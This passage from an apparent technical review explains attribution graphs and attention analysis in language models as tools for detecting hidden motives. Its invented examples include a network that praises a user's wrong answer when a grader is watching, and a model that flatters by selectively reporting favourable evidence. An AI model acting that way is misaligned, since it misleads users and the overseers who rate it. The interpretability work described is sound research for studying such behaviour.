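Freezing is meant to make contributions add up. If a quantity is the sum of 3 and −1, each part's share is clear, but there is no single correct way to divide credit for a product between its factors. In the local replacement model, the steps between one feature and the next are all additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold.

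An attribution graph is a map of these contributions for one prompt. It has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes, and the possible next tokens that the model considers likely. A feature that is active at two tokens counts as two nodes. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $f_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between them. "Virtual" means that the original network contains no single connection with this value. Researchers calculate it by adding up all the routes from what the source writes to what the target reads:

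$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t} \, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads, and the matrix *J* combines the routes from each of those layers to the target. At each layer on a route, the signal either stays at its token unchanged or passes through an attention head. A head multiplies the signal by its frozen attention weight and by its OV circuit, the matrix that determines what information it moves. When the two features are at the same token and no head is involved, the virtual weight is the product of decoder and encoder that Dunefsky and colleagues used, which doesn't vary with the prompt. The contribution of routes through attention varies with the prompt because the attention pattern does.

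A target's total input, before its threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$u_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

If $u_t$ exceeds the threshold, the feature activates at that value and has outgoing edges. Error nodes have only outgoing edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. Researchers compute the edges one target at a time, using a single backward pass through the frozen model to get the contributions of all that target's sources.

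### Two networks with the same features

An invented example shows what edges add to a list of features. Networks A and B both answer a user who has made a mistake in a maths problem and will rate the reply. In both, an SAE at a middle layer learns the same dictionary, and two of its features are active: "the reader is a grader" at 2.0 and "the answer is wrong" at 1.0. Both networks also have a later feature, "agree with the user", with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose transcoders trained on the two networks include these three features, all at the same token. The networks differ only in one virtual weight.

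| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "the reader is a grader" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Activation of "the answer is wrong" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight from "grader" to "agree" | 0 | 1.5 |
| Edge from "grader" to "agree" | 0 | 3.0 |
| Edge from "wrong" to "agree" | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total input to "agree" | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reply | corrects the mistake | praises the answer |

An investigator who has only the middle-layer dictionary can't tell the two networks apart, because both represent the grader and the mistake. A dictionary for the later layer would show that "agree with the user" is active only in B, but it would show the same thing if B were agreeing because the user had been insistent.

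Because the graph identifies the cause, investigators can use it to make predictions. If they inhibit the grader feature in B, the total input to "agree" should fall from 2.0 to −1.0, and B should correct the mistake. The same intervention should change nothing in A. B should also correct the mistake whenever nothing in the conversation suggests that anyone will rate the reply.

The weight, unlike the edge, is also the same in every conversation. In a conversation without a grader, the edge in B is 0, as it always is in A, but the weight is still 1.5. An edge in one conversation is therefore at most a sign of a lasting goal. A goal would also involve much more than one weight. If B were pursuing high ratings, we would expect the grader feature to have similar connections to other features that serve the same end, such as ones for praising weak work or leaving out criticism.

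Reading weights directly is harder in a real model. Millions of features write to and read from the same residual stream, so almost any two have some virtual weight between them, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest weights of a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model, many led to features with no clear connection to games. More of the top connections made sense once they also accounted for how strongly the two features tend to be active together. The weights were easiest to read within a narrow domain. Among the features active on two-digit addition, for example, those for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5.

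### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers cut it down to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. They first convert the edges into each target to absolute values and scale them to add up to 1. In network B the edges of 3.0 and −1.0 become shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The influence of one node on another along a path is the product of the shares on that path. If "agree with the user" has a share of 0.8 in the input to the reply's first word, the grader feature's influence on that word by this path is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Adding up all the paths, of every length, gives the node's total influence. With *A* now standing for the matrix of shares, the total is

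$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from the parts of the graph that remain, counting pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a lenient setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a strict setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

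Pruning works well for finding what mainly produced a given word, but less well for finding a hidden motive. A motive could have a weak influence on most outputs and be decisive only occasionally, so on most prompts pruning could remove its features.

A pruned graph is still too detailed to take in at once, so researchers group nodes by hand into supernodes. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three different features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and letter cases, but only its first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one supernode. They tried to automate this step, but no method could make all the groupings they needed. A published diagram of a mechanism therefore includes a good deal of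 human judgement about which features belong together.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the best-known example of the method, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably reason in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model could produce the same output by reasoning this way or by having memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text.

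In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed, the "Dallas" features promote a group of "Texas" features. The features for the word "capital" promote a group that they labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capital cities more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a memorised association at the same time.

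The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groupings of the features beforehand, then inhibited one group at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin", while "Texas" stayed about the same. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

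Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The technique holds the model's activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are bound to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

The strongest evidence comes from swapping features between prompts. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with "California" features in the middle. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Inhibition alone can change an answer merely by disrupting the network, but disruption would not be expected to produce the substituted state's capital. The result suggests that later layers use whichever state is represented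 at this step to look up its capital. Some other swaps, with substitutes that weren't US states, worked only when the researchers injected the new features more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

Predictions from a graph aren't always this exact. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the separate pathways Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to compute the size and the last digit of 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the size and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Both interventions changed the last digit and left the size roughly right, so the separation of the pathways is better supported than any explanation of the specific wrong digits.

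### Open tools and replication

Outsiders could not inspect the models and transcoders behind these first graphs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions. It works with openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the website Neuronpedia offers a version that requires no programming.

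They repeated the Dallas experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. When they multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and the California features' by 10, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. They also gave the model the beginning of a Spanish sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. It normally continued in Spanish, with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they reversed the Spanish features, it continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics", so the sport stayed the same. These experiments are good evidence that the method transfers to a much smaller model from another company, but they are weaker as an independent check because two of the paper's four authors had helped develop the original method.

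Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote its own circuit-tracing code for *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* and trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. It chose a task that other researchers had already partly reverse-engineered by different means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The earlier work had found neurons that, for any starting year, raise the probability of later years and lower the probability of earlier ones.

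Goodfire's graph contained relevant and interpretable features, but it broke the computation into different parts from those in the earlier analysis of the same model. The most influential feature promoted large numbers, especially those over 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Goodfire, think some features are probably narrow because of how sparsity training rewards transcoders. If so, one general rule in the model could appear in the graphs as many special cases, and an investigator looking for a general aim could find only separate, narrow features.

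The joint review also found that cross-layer transcoders generally performed better than per-layer ones on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, even with the same number of parameters. The gap was not dramatic, so groups without enough compute for cross-layer transcoders can still do useful work. The compute needed to train them is also falling. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features on a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours, using eight H100s. Its replacement score was about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output led back through features to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs, with per-layer transcoders, to models that process images as well as text.

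The replicated mechanisms mostly concern facts, numbers, grammar and spelling, where researchers know what a correct computation would look like. Hanna and colleagues note that nobody had yet systematically used these circuits to study safety-relevant behaviour such as refusals and jailbreaks. They also note that researchers still don't know how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one account of how a model performs a task.

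## What attribution graphs leave out about attention

Researchers freeze attention patterns when they build an attribution graph, so if a model makes a choice by picking which part of the prompt to use, the graph doesn't show why it picked that part.

### Attention weights as constants

The graph includes a head's OV circuit but not its QK circuit, which determines where the head moves information from. At each position the head computes a query vector, which it compares with a key vector at the same position and at every earlier one. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

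$$\alpha_{q,k} = \frac{e^{s_{q,k}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s_{q,k'}}}$$

Here $s_{q,k}$ is the score from position *q* to position *k*, and the sum is over all positions the head can attend to from *q*.

Suppose a novelist pastes in two reviews of her book, one favourable and one hostile, and asks for a one-sentence summary. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one head attends only to the last word of each review, with a score of 3 for the favourable one and 1 for the hostile one. The attention weights are then $e^3/(e^3+e^1) \approx 0.88$ and $e^1/(e^3+e^1) \approx 0.12$, and the graph contains them as constants. It would show that most of what reached the summary came from the favourable review, which explains why the summary is kind, but it would not show where the scores came from. The head may give the longer review a higher score, or the model may have a feature for "the user hopes for praise"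 that raises the scores of favourable passages.

These two explanations lead to different predictions, but the graph can't distinguish between them. If the feature for the user's hopes accounts for two of the three points, removing it leaves scores of 1 and 1. The weights then become 0.5 each, and the summary should be mixed. In the graph, the weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12 whatever happens to that feature.

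Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. They chose their published case studies from prompts where attention was not central, so we can't infer from those successes how often the graphs are enough. Even in their graph of the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" had almost no influence on the output. They suspect the word mattered mainly by changing where heads attended.

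### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap with a method called QK attribution. It works on attention scores, which are easier to take apart than attention weights. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score is

$$s_{q,k} = (W_Q h_q)^\top (W_K h_k) = h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k$$

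where $h_q$ and $h_k$ are the residual stream at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's trained matrices, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. An SAE describes each residual stream as a sum of active features, a constant offset and an error. Putting these sums in place of $h_q$ and $h_k$ and multiplying out gives

$$s_{q,k} = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{q}\, f_j^{k}\, (d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j) + r_{q,k}$$

where $f_i^q$ is the activation of feature *i* at the query position, $d_i$ is its direction, and $r_{q,k}$ collects every product that involves an offset or an error. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and all the terms together equal the score. In the example of the reviews, one such pair is "the user hopes for praise" at 2.0 on the query side and "favourable opinion" at 1.0 on the key side. If $d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$ is 1.0 for this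 pair, it contributes 2.0 of the 3 points.

With about 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions, so investigators sort the terms by size and read the largest. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, so the formula needs adjusting to account for positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain.

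Earlier researchers had used the same expansion in less depth. For instance, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) examines how single SAE features produce an important attention weight. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to connect the expansion to an attribution graph, so that investigators can tell which heads are worth expanding.

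### Which heads carried an edge

An edge between two transcoder features sums the contributions of all the routes between them, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. With 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one head or bypass them all, which gives 13 options per layer. Two features five layers apart therefore have 371,293 possible routes, and two features ten layers apart have about 138 billion. These counts exclude the different tokens a route could pass through. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. Splitting an edge into the contributions of particular heads therefore takes too much computation in an ordinary attribution graph.

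Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and computing edges only between features in neighbouring layers. A signal can then pass through at most one head before it reaches the next set of features. Each edge is the sum of a part that attention carried, a part that went through the MLP layer, and a part that simply stayed in the residual stream. For a source feature *s* at position $p_s$ and a target feature *t* at position $p_t$, the attention part is

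$$\sum_{h} f_s\, f_t\, (d_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s)\; \alpha^{h}_{p_t,p_s}$$

where $W_{OV}^h$ is the OV matrix of head *h* and $\alpha^h_{p_t,p_s}$ is the weight that the head gives to the source's position. Each term in the sum is the head loading of one head. Suppose the source has an activation of 2, the target an activation of 1, and two heads both have an OV term of 0.5. If their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.10, their loadings are 0.88 and 0.10, so the first head carried about nine tenths of this part of the edge. An investigator would then look at the QK attributions of the first head.

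This makes the steps through MLP layers nonlinear, so the difficulty that led researchers to use transcoders returns. Kamath and colleagues concede that the resulting edges may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt being studied. They also tried two alternatives that keep the transcoders, but in both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Aunt Sally

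In the first test case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, which means repeating what followed a word the last time it appeared. The original graph showed a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text.

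Head loadings traced that edge to a small set of heads. According to the QK attributions, these heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the first "Sally", but only from the input to the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, which were between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The information that the heads could move was unchanged, so the effect must have come from where they attended.

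They had to alter so many heads because others seem to compensate. When one head stops attending to a token, a later one may start. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't altering, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many.

A different group of heads had already brought the "aunt" information to the first "Sally" by matching "first name" features on the query side with features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. The analysis ignores word order, which would matter in a text with several aunts, where the model should look back to the nearest one.

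Several matches can happen in one attention head at once. When an aunt is called Mary Sue and the text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", "Mary" on the query side matches "token after Mary" on the key side. Features for the names of aunts and uncles also match each other. Pairing a query feature from one match with a key feature from the other contributes little, so the attention score is roughly the sum of at least two independent matches.

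### The end of World War II

In the second case, the model reads the question "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers B. Here too, the original graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list. Ameisen and colleagues had guessed that the model marks the right option with a "correct answer" feature and that later heads attend to the marked option, but their method could not test this.

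QK attributions support it. The heads that carry the edge to the output respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. They attend more to correct answers in any context, because the constant offset on the query side contributes part of the attention score, and this preference is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the "correct answer" feature on option B and, in further runs, also adding it to option A or option C. They report that the model's responses validated the mechanism.

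This account explains how the model found the option it had marked as correct, but still not how it came to mark that one. The "correct answer" feature on 1945 seems to draw on features for the question and for 1945 as the year the war ended, but error nodes hide most of what arrived from other tokens.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing what attention heads do across ordinary text, to re-examine a head that selects answers in this way. None of the passages on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. A sentiment-labelling task and a dialogue between two speakers involved different features, but the head still behaved similarly, attending to content that the model had already marked as relevant to what it was about to write and copying it. Luger and colleagues lean towards seeing this as one general behaviour but aren't convinced, partly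 because they have no description of it precise enough to test against every example.

### The colour of a banana

The third case is the most relevant to the search for goals. Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Yes" when asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the mechanism we might expect, in which the model recalls that bananas are yellow and compares that with the colour in the question.

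In the yellow version, the answer traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and in the red version to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the word "banana", and the source features were too similar to explain the different results. However, different heads carried the signals. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour on the query side fits and then add the "plausible" feature, while discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't fit and add the "discordant" feature. The pair banana and yellow raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and the pair banana and red does the opposite.

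On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, only on the query side of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and even moderate changes switched the answer to "No". Scaling the output of one head could also reverse an answer, but concordance heads had to be scaled more to turn "No" into "Yes" than discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may need to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failed check is enough to reject it.

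The same heads behave similarly on "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?". Query-side features for numbers five apart match the "5" and conflict with the "6", and the model doesn't seem to work out the sum first. Because the heads play the same roles in this second domain, the banana result is less likely to be a quirk of one prompt. It is unknown how many other kinds of properties these heads can check.

### Competition, inhibition and error

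QK attribution explains scores, but a head's attention weights depend on how the scores compare with one another. In the reviews example, the favourable review could keep its score of 3 and still fall from a weight of 0.88 to 0.12 if the hostile review's score rose from 1 to 5. A feature pair that added two points to every position's score would appear near the top of each list but have no effect on the weights. To explain why a head attended more to one passage than to the others, an investigator has to compare their scores.

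QK attributions provide the data for this comparison, since they are available for every position and include negative terms. But Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects, so someone has to look for them by hand. A year later, Luger and colleagues were still studying one query and one key at a time. They note that this approach would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B."

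One of their heads often attended between places and people, with no obvious logic. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one was foreign. In 98 per cent of these, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream a country resembles its own cities, but the head gives it a query vector that points away from their keys (an average similarity of −0.47, against about zero for cities elsewhere). A list of the largest positive terms would miss this inhibition of the country's own cities.

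In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. No one could have guessed the reason from the words alone. Even knowing this mechanism, Luger and colleagues think they have explained only part of what the head does.

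Inhibition is a problem for attribution graphs generally, because they include only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that other features switch off when a question mentions someone well known. The model answers partly because these features are inactive, but the graph omits them unless an investigator adds them by hand.

Error nodes are a third obstacle, especially on unusual text. When a request for malware had scrambled capitalization and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what led the model to refuse.

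### Replacing attention layers with sparse units

The methods so far take the model's own heads as their units of analysis, but a head may be no better a unit than a neuron. Luger and colleagues found one early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated functions. It measures line lengths by attending from one line break to the previous one, links the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front, and joins the pieces of long words. Several heads may also share one function. This is attention superposition, the counterpart of superposition among neurons.

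The evidence for attention superposition is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, whose features move from token to token along learned mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features looked worse. They call this work preliminary. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model.

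Multi-token transcoders borrow their attention patterns from the model, so they can't be used to explain how the patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues first tried to train a wide replacement layer that forms its own patterns, but gave up after difficulties in training. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University got a version of that idea to work in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They call it Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. Like a transcoder, Lorsa is trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, but it consists of thousands of small attention heads that can each write in only one direction. Only the most active heads contribute for each token.

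For Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer, a Lorsa layer has about 6,000 units, with 64 active per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Lorsa layer replaces 32 heads with about 32,000 units, with 128 active per token, and has eight times as many parameters as the original layer. Giving each unit its own smaller QK circuit damaged performance, so in Pythia each group of 64 units shares one, for a total of 96 circuits. He and colleagues admit that this sharing makes it unclear whether each unit can be understood separately.

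Many of the units were interpretable. The automated scoring method used for SAE features rated Lorsa units on Pythia higher than SAE features in six comparisons and lower in three, with 15 ties. When Llama computed 36 + 62, three units retrieved the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and another to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Other units attended from every later token in the sentence to words on one theme, such as the presidency, perhaps to keep the model's vocabulary on topic. About a quarter of the units spanned several of the original heads.

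Lorsa also wasted most of its capacity because most of its units were never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this to starting training from random directions, even though attention outputs lie mostly within one part of the available space. Starting inside that part sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction.

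Lorsa and transcoders together replace both kinds of layer. The release notes of *Llamascopium*, software from the Fudan team OpenMOSS, date these complete replacement models to February 2026. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a public version for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, with a new graph of the Dallas and Austin prompt. These graphs show attention units as nodes beside the transcoder features, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes. Selecting an attention unit shows the query and key features, singly and in pairs, that contributed most to its attention.

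A complete replacement model saves an investigator from working out head loadings separately, but it also approximates more of the original model. Kamath and colleagues preferred SAEs because errors build up across layers, and a graph with approximate attention carries the same risk. Luger and colleagues see another limit. Each unit writes in one direction, so a single behaviour that moves many kinds of content, such as copying, is divided among many units. The QK circuits also remain complicated and hard to label simply.

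*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* keeps the model's original attention heads and splits the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few simple parts. In large language models, some of these parts correspond to categories of meaning and others to features that bind items together.

### Preferences that work by selection

Whether this gap matters for finding a motive depends on how the motive acts. A model that flatters by choosing what to mention could have an ordinary graph. In the example of the reviews, every edge would run from something in the favourable review to a matching word in the summary. An honest model might have an identical graph if its user had asked only for the good points.

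Pruning makes the gap worse, because it keeps nodes for their influence along edges, and a feature that acts only by changing attention has no such edge. A feature for "the user hopes for praise" would tend to disappear from the graph, leaving nothing to prompt an investigator to test it. Several of the behaviours that people worry about most in AI systems depend on attention in this way, such as reporting only the convenient evidence or following one instruction in a long prompt and neglecting another.

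But a preference can also act without any selection. If a model adds "what a wonderful poem" to its reply, something raised the probability of those words, and the graph can show the cause if it is a feature in the dictionary. Network B in the previous section was an example, with its edge from the grader feature to the agreeing feature. Frozen attention doesn't prevent this, even when the two features are at different tokens, as long as the heads would have attended to the same places anyway.

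Attention scores depend on features in the residual stream, so an SAE might contain the feature that determines where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues found the "correct answer" features, and showed by intervention that they mattered, without using QK attributions. An investigator who suspects a feature can strengthen it in two runs, one with attention frozen at its original values and one in which the model recomputes attention. The difference between the results is the part of the effect that comes from changes in attention. This test only works if the investigator already suspects the feature, and a graph that omits the feature won't identify it.

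Similar features on the word "banana" led to opposite answers because different heads carried them, so comparing those features alone would have missed the difference. That favours looking for a goal in the computation rather than in a concept. The answer-selecting head suggests the reverse. If one general head copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, a flattering model and an honest one could share that head and differ in which passages their features mark.

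## How far a mechanism found on one prompt shows a lasting tendency

An attribution graph explains one token of one reply, whereas a goal is a tendency across many situations. Suppose a graph shows that a feature for "the reader is a grader" raised the probability of praise in one conversation. The graph describes a replacement model that approximates the original, so the original may produce the praise in some other way. Even if the original works as the graph indicates, it may do so only in that conversation. Investigators have to rule out both possibilities before treating the graph as evidence of a motive.

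### Does the model take the steps in the graph?

Ameisen and colleagues measured mechanistic faithfulness by changing features and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded how the activity of later features changed. The influence of one feature on another calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. As in the Dallas experiments, some of this agreement was guaranteed, so only the indirect effects test the graphs.

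They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two models' shifts was about 0.8, where 1 means the activations shifted in the same direction and 0 means the shifts were unrelated. The discrepancies compounded in later layers. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model does not.

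These results seem to conflict with successes such as changing "Austin" to "Sacramento", but those experiments were a much weaker test of the graph. They changed whole groups of features, tested only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and usually used the layers where the effect was largest. In principle a graph predicts the effect of any feature on any other at any layer, and such experiments cannot test predictions that detailed. The method can support a broad claim such as "grader features promote praise", but a claim about a long chain of steps through the network needs a separate check of its later links in the original model.

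### Mechanisms that only the transcoder has

An SAE can be incomplete or awkward to use, but if its features are interpretable and rebuild the activations, it is a valid description of what the activations contain. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that a transcoder, which also describes how a layer computes its output from its input, can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the layer's.

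Olah's example is a network that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives. Two neurons per number do this exactly, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and a transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same two features. Olah then made a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, make up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that activated on this input and output the answer to it. The original network processes this input in the same way as any other, but the sparsity penalty favours the additional feature because it activates in place of three others.

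The two mechanisms give the same outputs on the repeated input but different outputs on nearby inputs. Suppose the additional feature has the activation ReLU(2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − 5), which is 1 on the repeated input. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.5, only the first output of the original network changes, but the additional feature becomes inactive and no longer contributes to any of the three outputs.

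Language models probably do memorise some passages, so a feature for a single passage can reflect real memorisation, but the transcoder alone won't show whether it does. For example, a chat model's training data may contain the same polite phrases thousands of times. A transcoder could learn a special feature for one of them even if the model produces it by a general rule, and an investigator would then mistake a general tendency for a memorised phrase.

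Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian (how each output responds to small changes in each input) as well as its outputs. In the toy network, this removed the additional feature but left some ordinary features slightly distorted. Features that have large weights but are barely active might let a transcoder bypass the requirement. Superposition also probably blurs a real model's Jacobian, so an exact match may not be desirable. Olah asks readers to treat the note like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

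### Steps that the transcoder skips

A per-layer transcoder can depart only so far from the original network's computation, because it has to reproduce each layer's output in one step. A cross-layer transcoder can depart further, because its early features can write directly to late layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the pair is true. One layer computes the two XORs and the next combines them.

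The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its eight active features, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table, and four of them each recognised one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. A graph based on this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, but when the connection between the real network's two layers is cut, the network can no longer produce the answer.

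The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder columns. A feature with one column of length 1 has a combined length of 1. Adding a second column of the same length, so that the feature also writes to another layer, raises the combined length only to √2, about 1.41. Activating a separate feature in the later layer would add a second full penalty.

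The longer write-up of the same project looks for signs of this in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2, nearly all the contribution to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but the contribution grew roughly evenly with depth with per-layer ones. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

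One reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can differ even if they give the same answer to every problem. They agreed that a test on unfamiliar inputs would be worthwhile.

Skipped steps matter for motives even on the reader's narrower view. One model may praise a poem because it represents a grader who will score the reply, while another has only learned to praise whenever the word "rate" appears. The two will behave differently when someone asks for a rating in unfamiliar words, because only the first has the intermediate step of representing a grader. A transcoder that favours short routes could drop that step and make the first model look like the second. For the same reason, the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be partly an artefact,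 although the experiments that swapped Texas for California are good evidence that the two-step route through Texas exists.

Some researchers try to avoid such approximations by training models that are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, then extracted small circuits for narrow tasks. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that these circuits, too, differ from the computations the models perform.

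### How many prompts the method can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They describe their case studies as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and they can't guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

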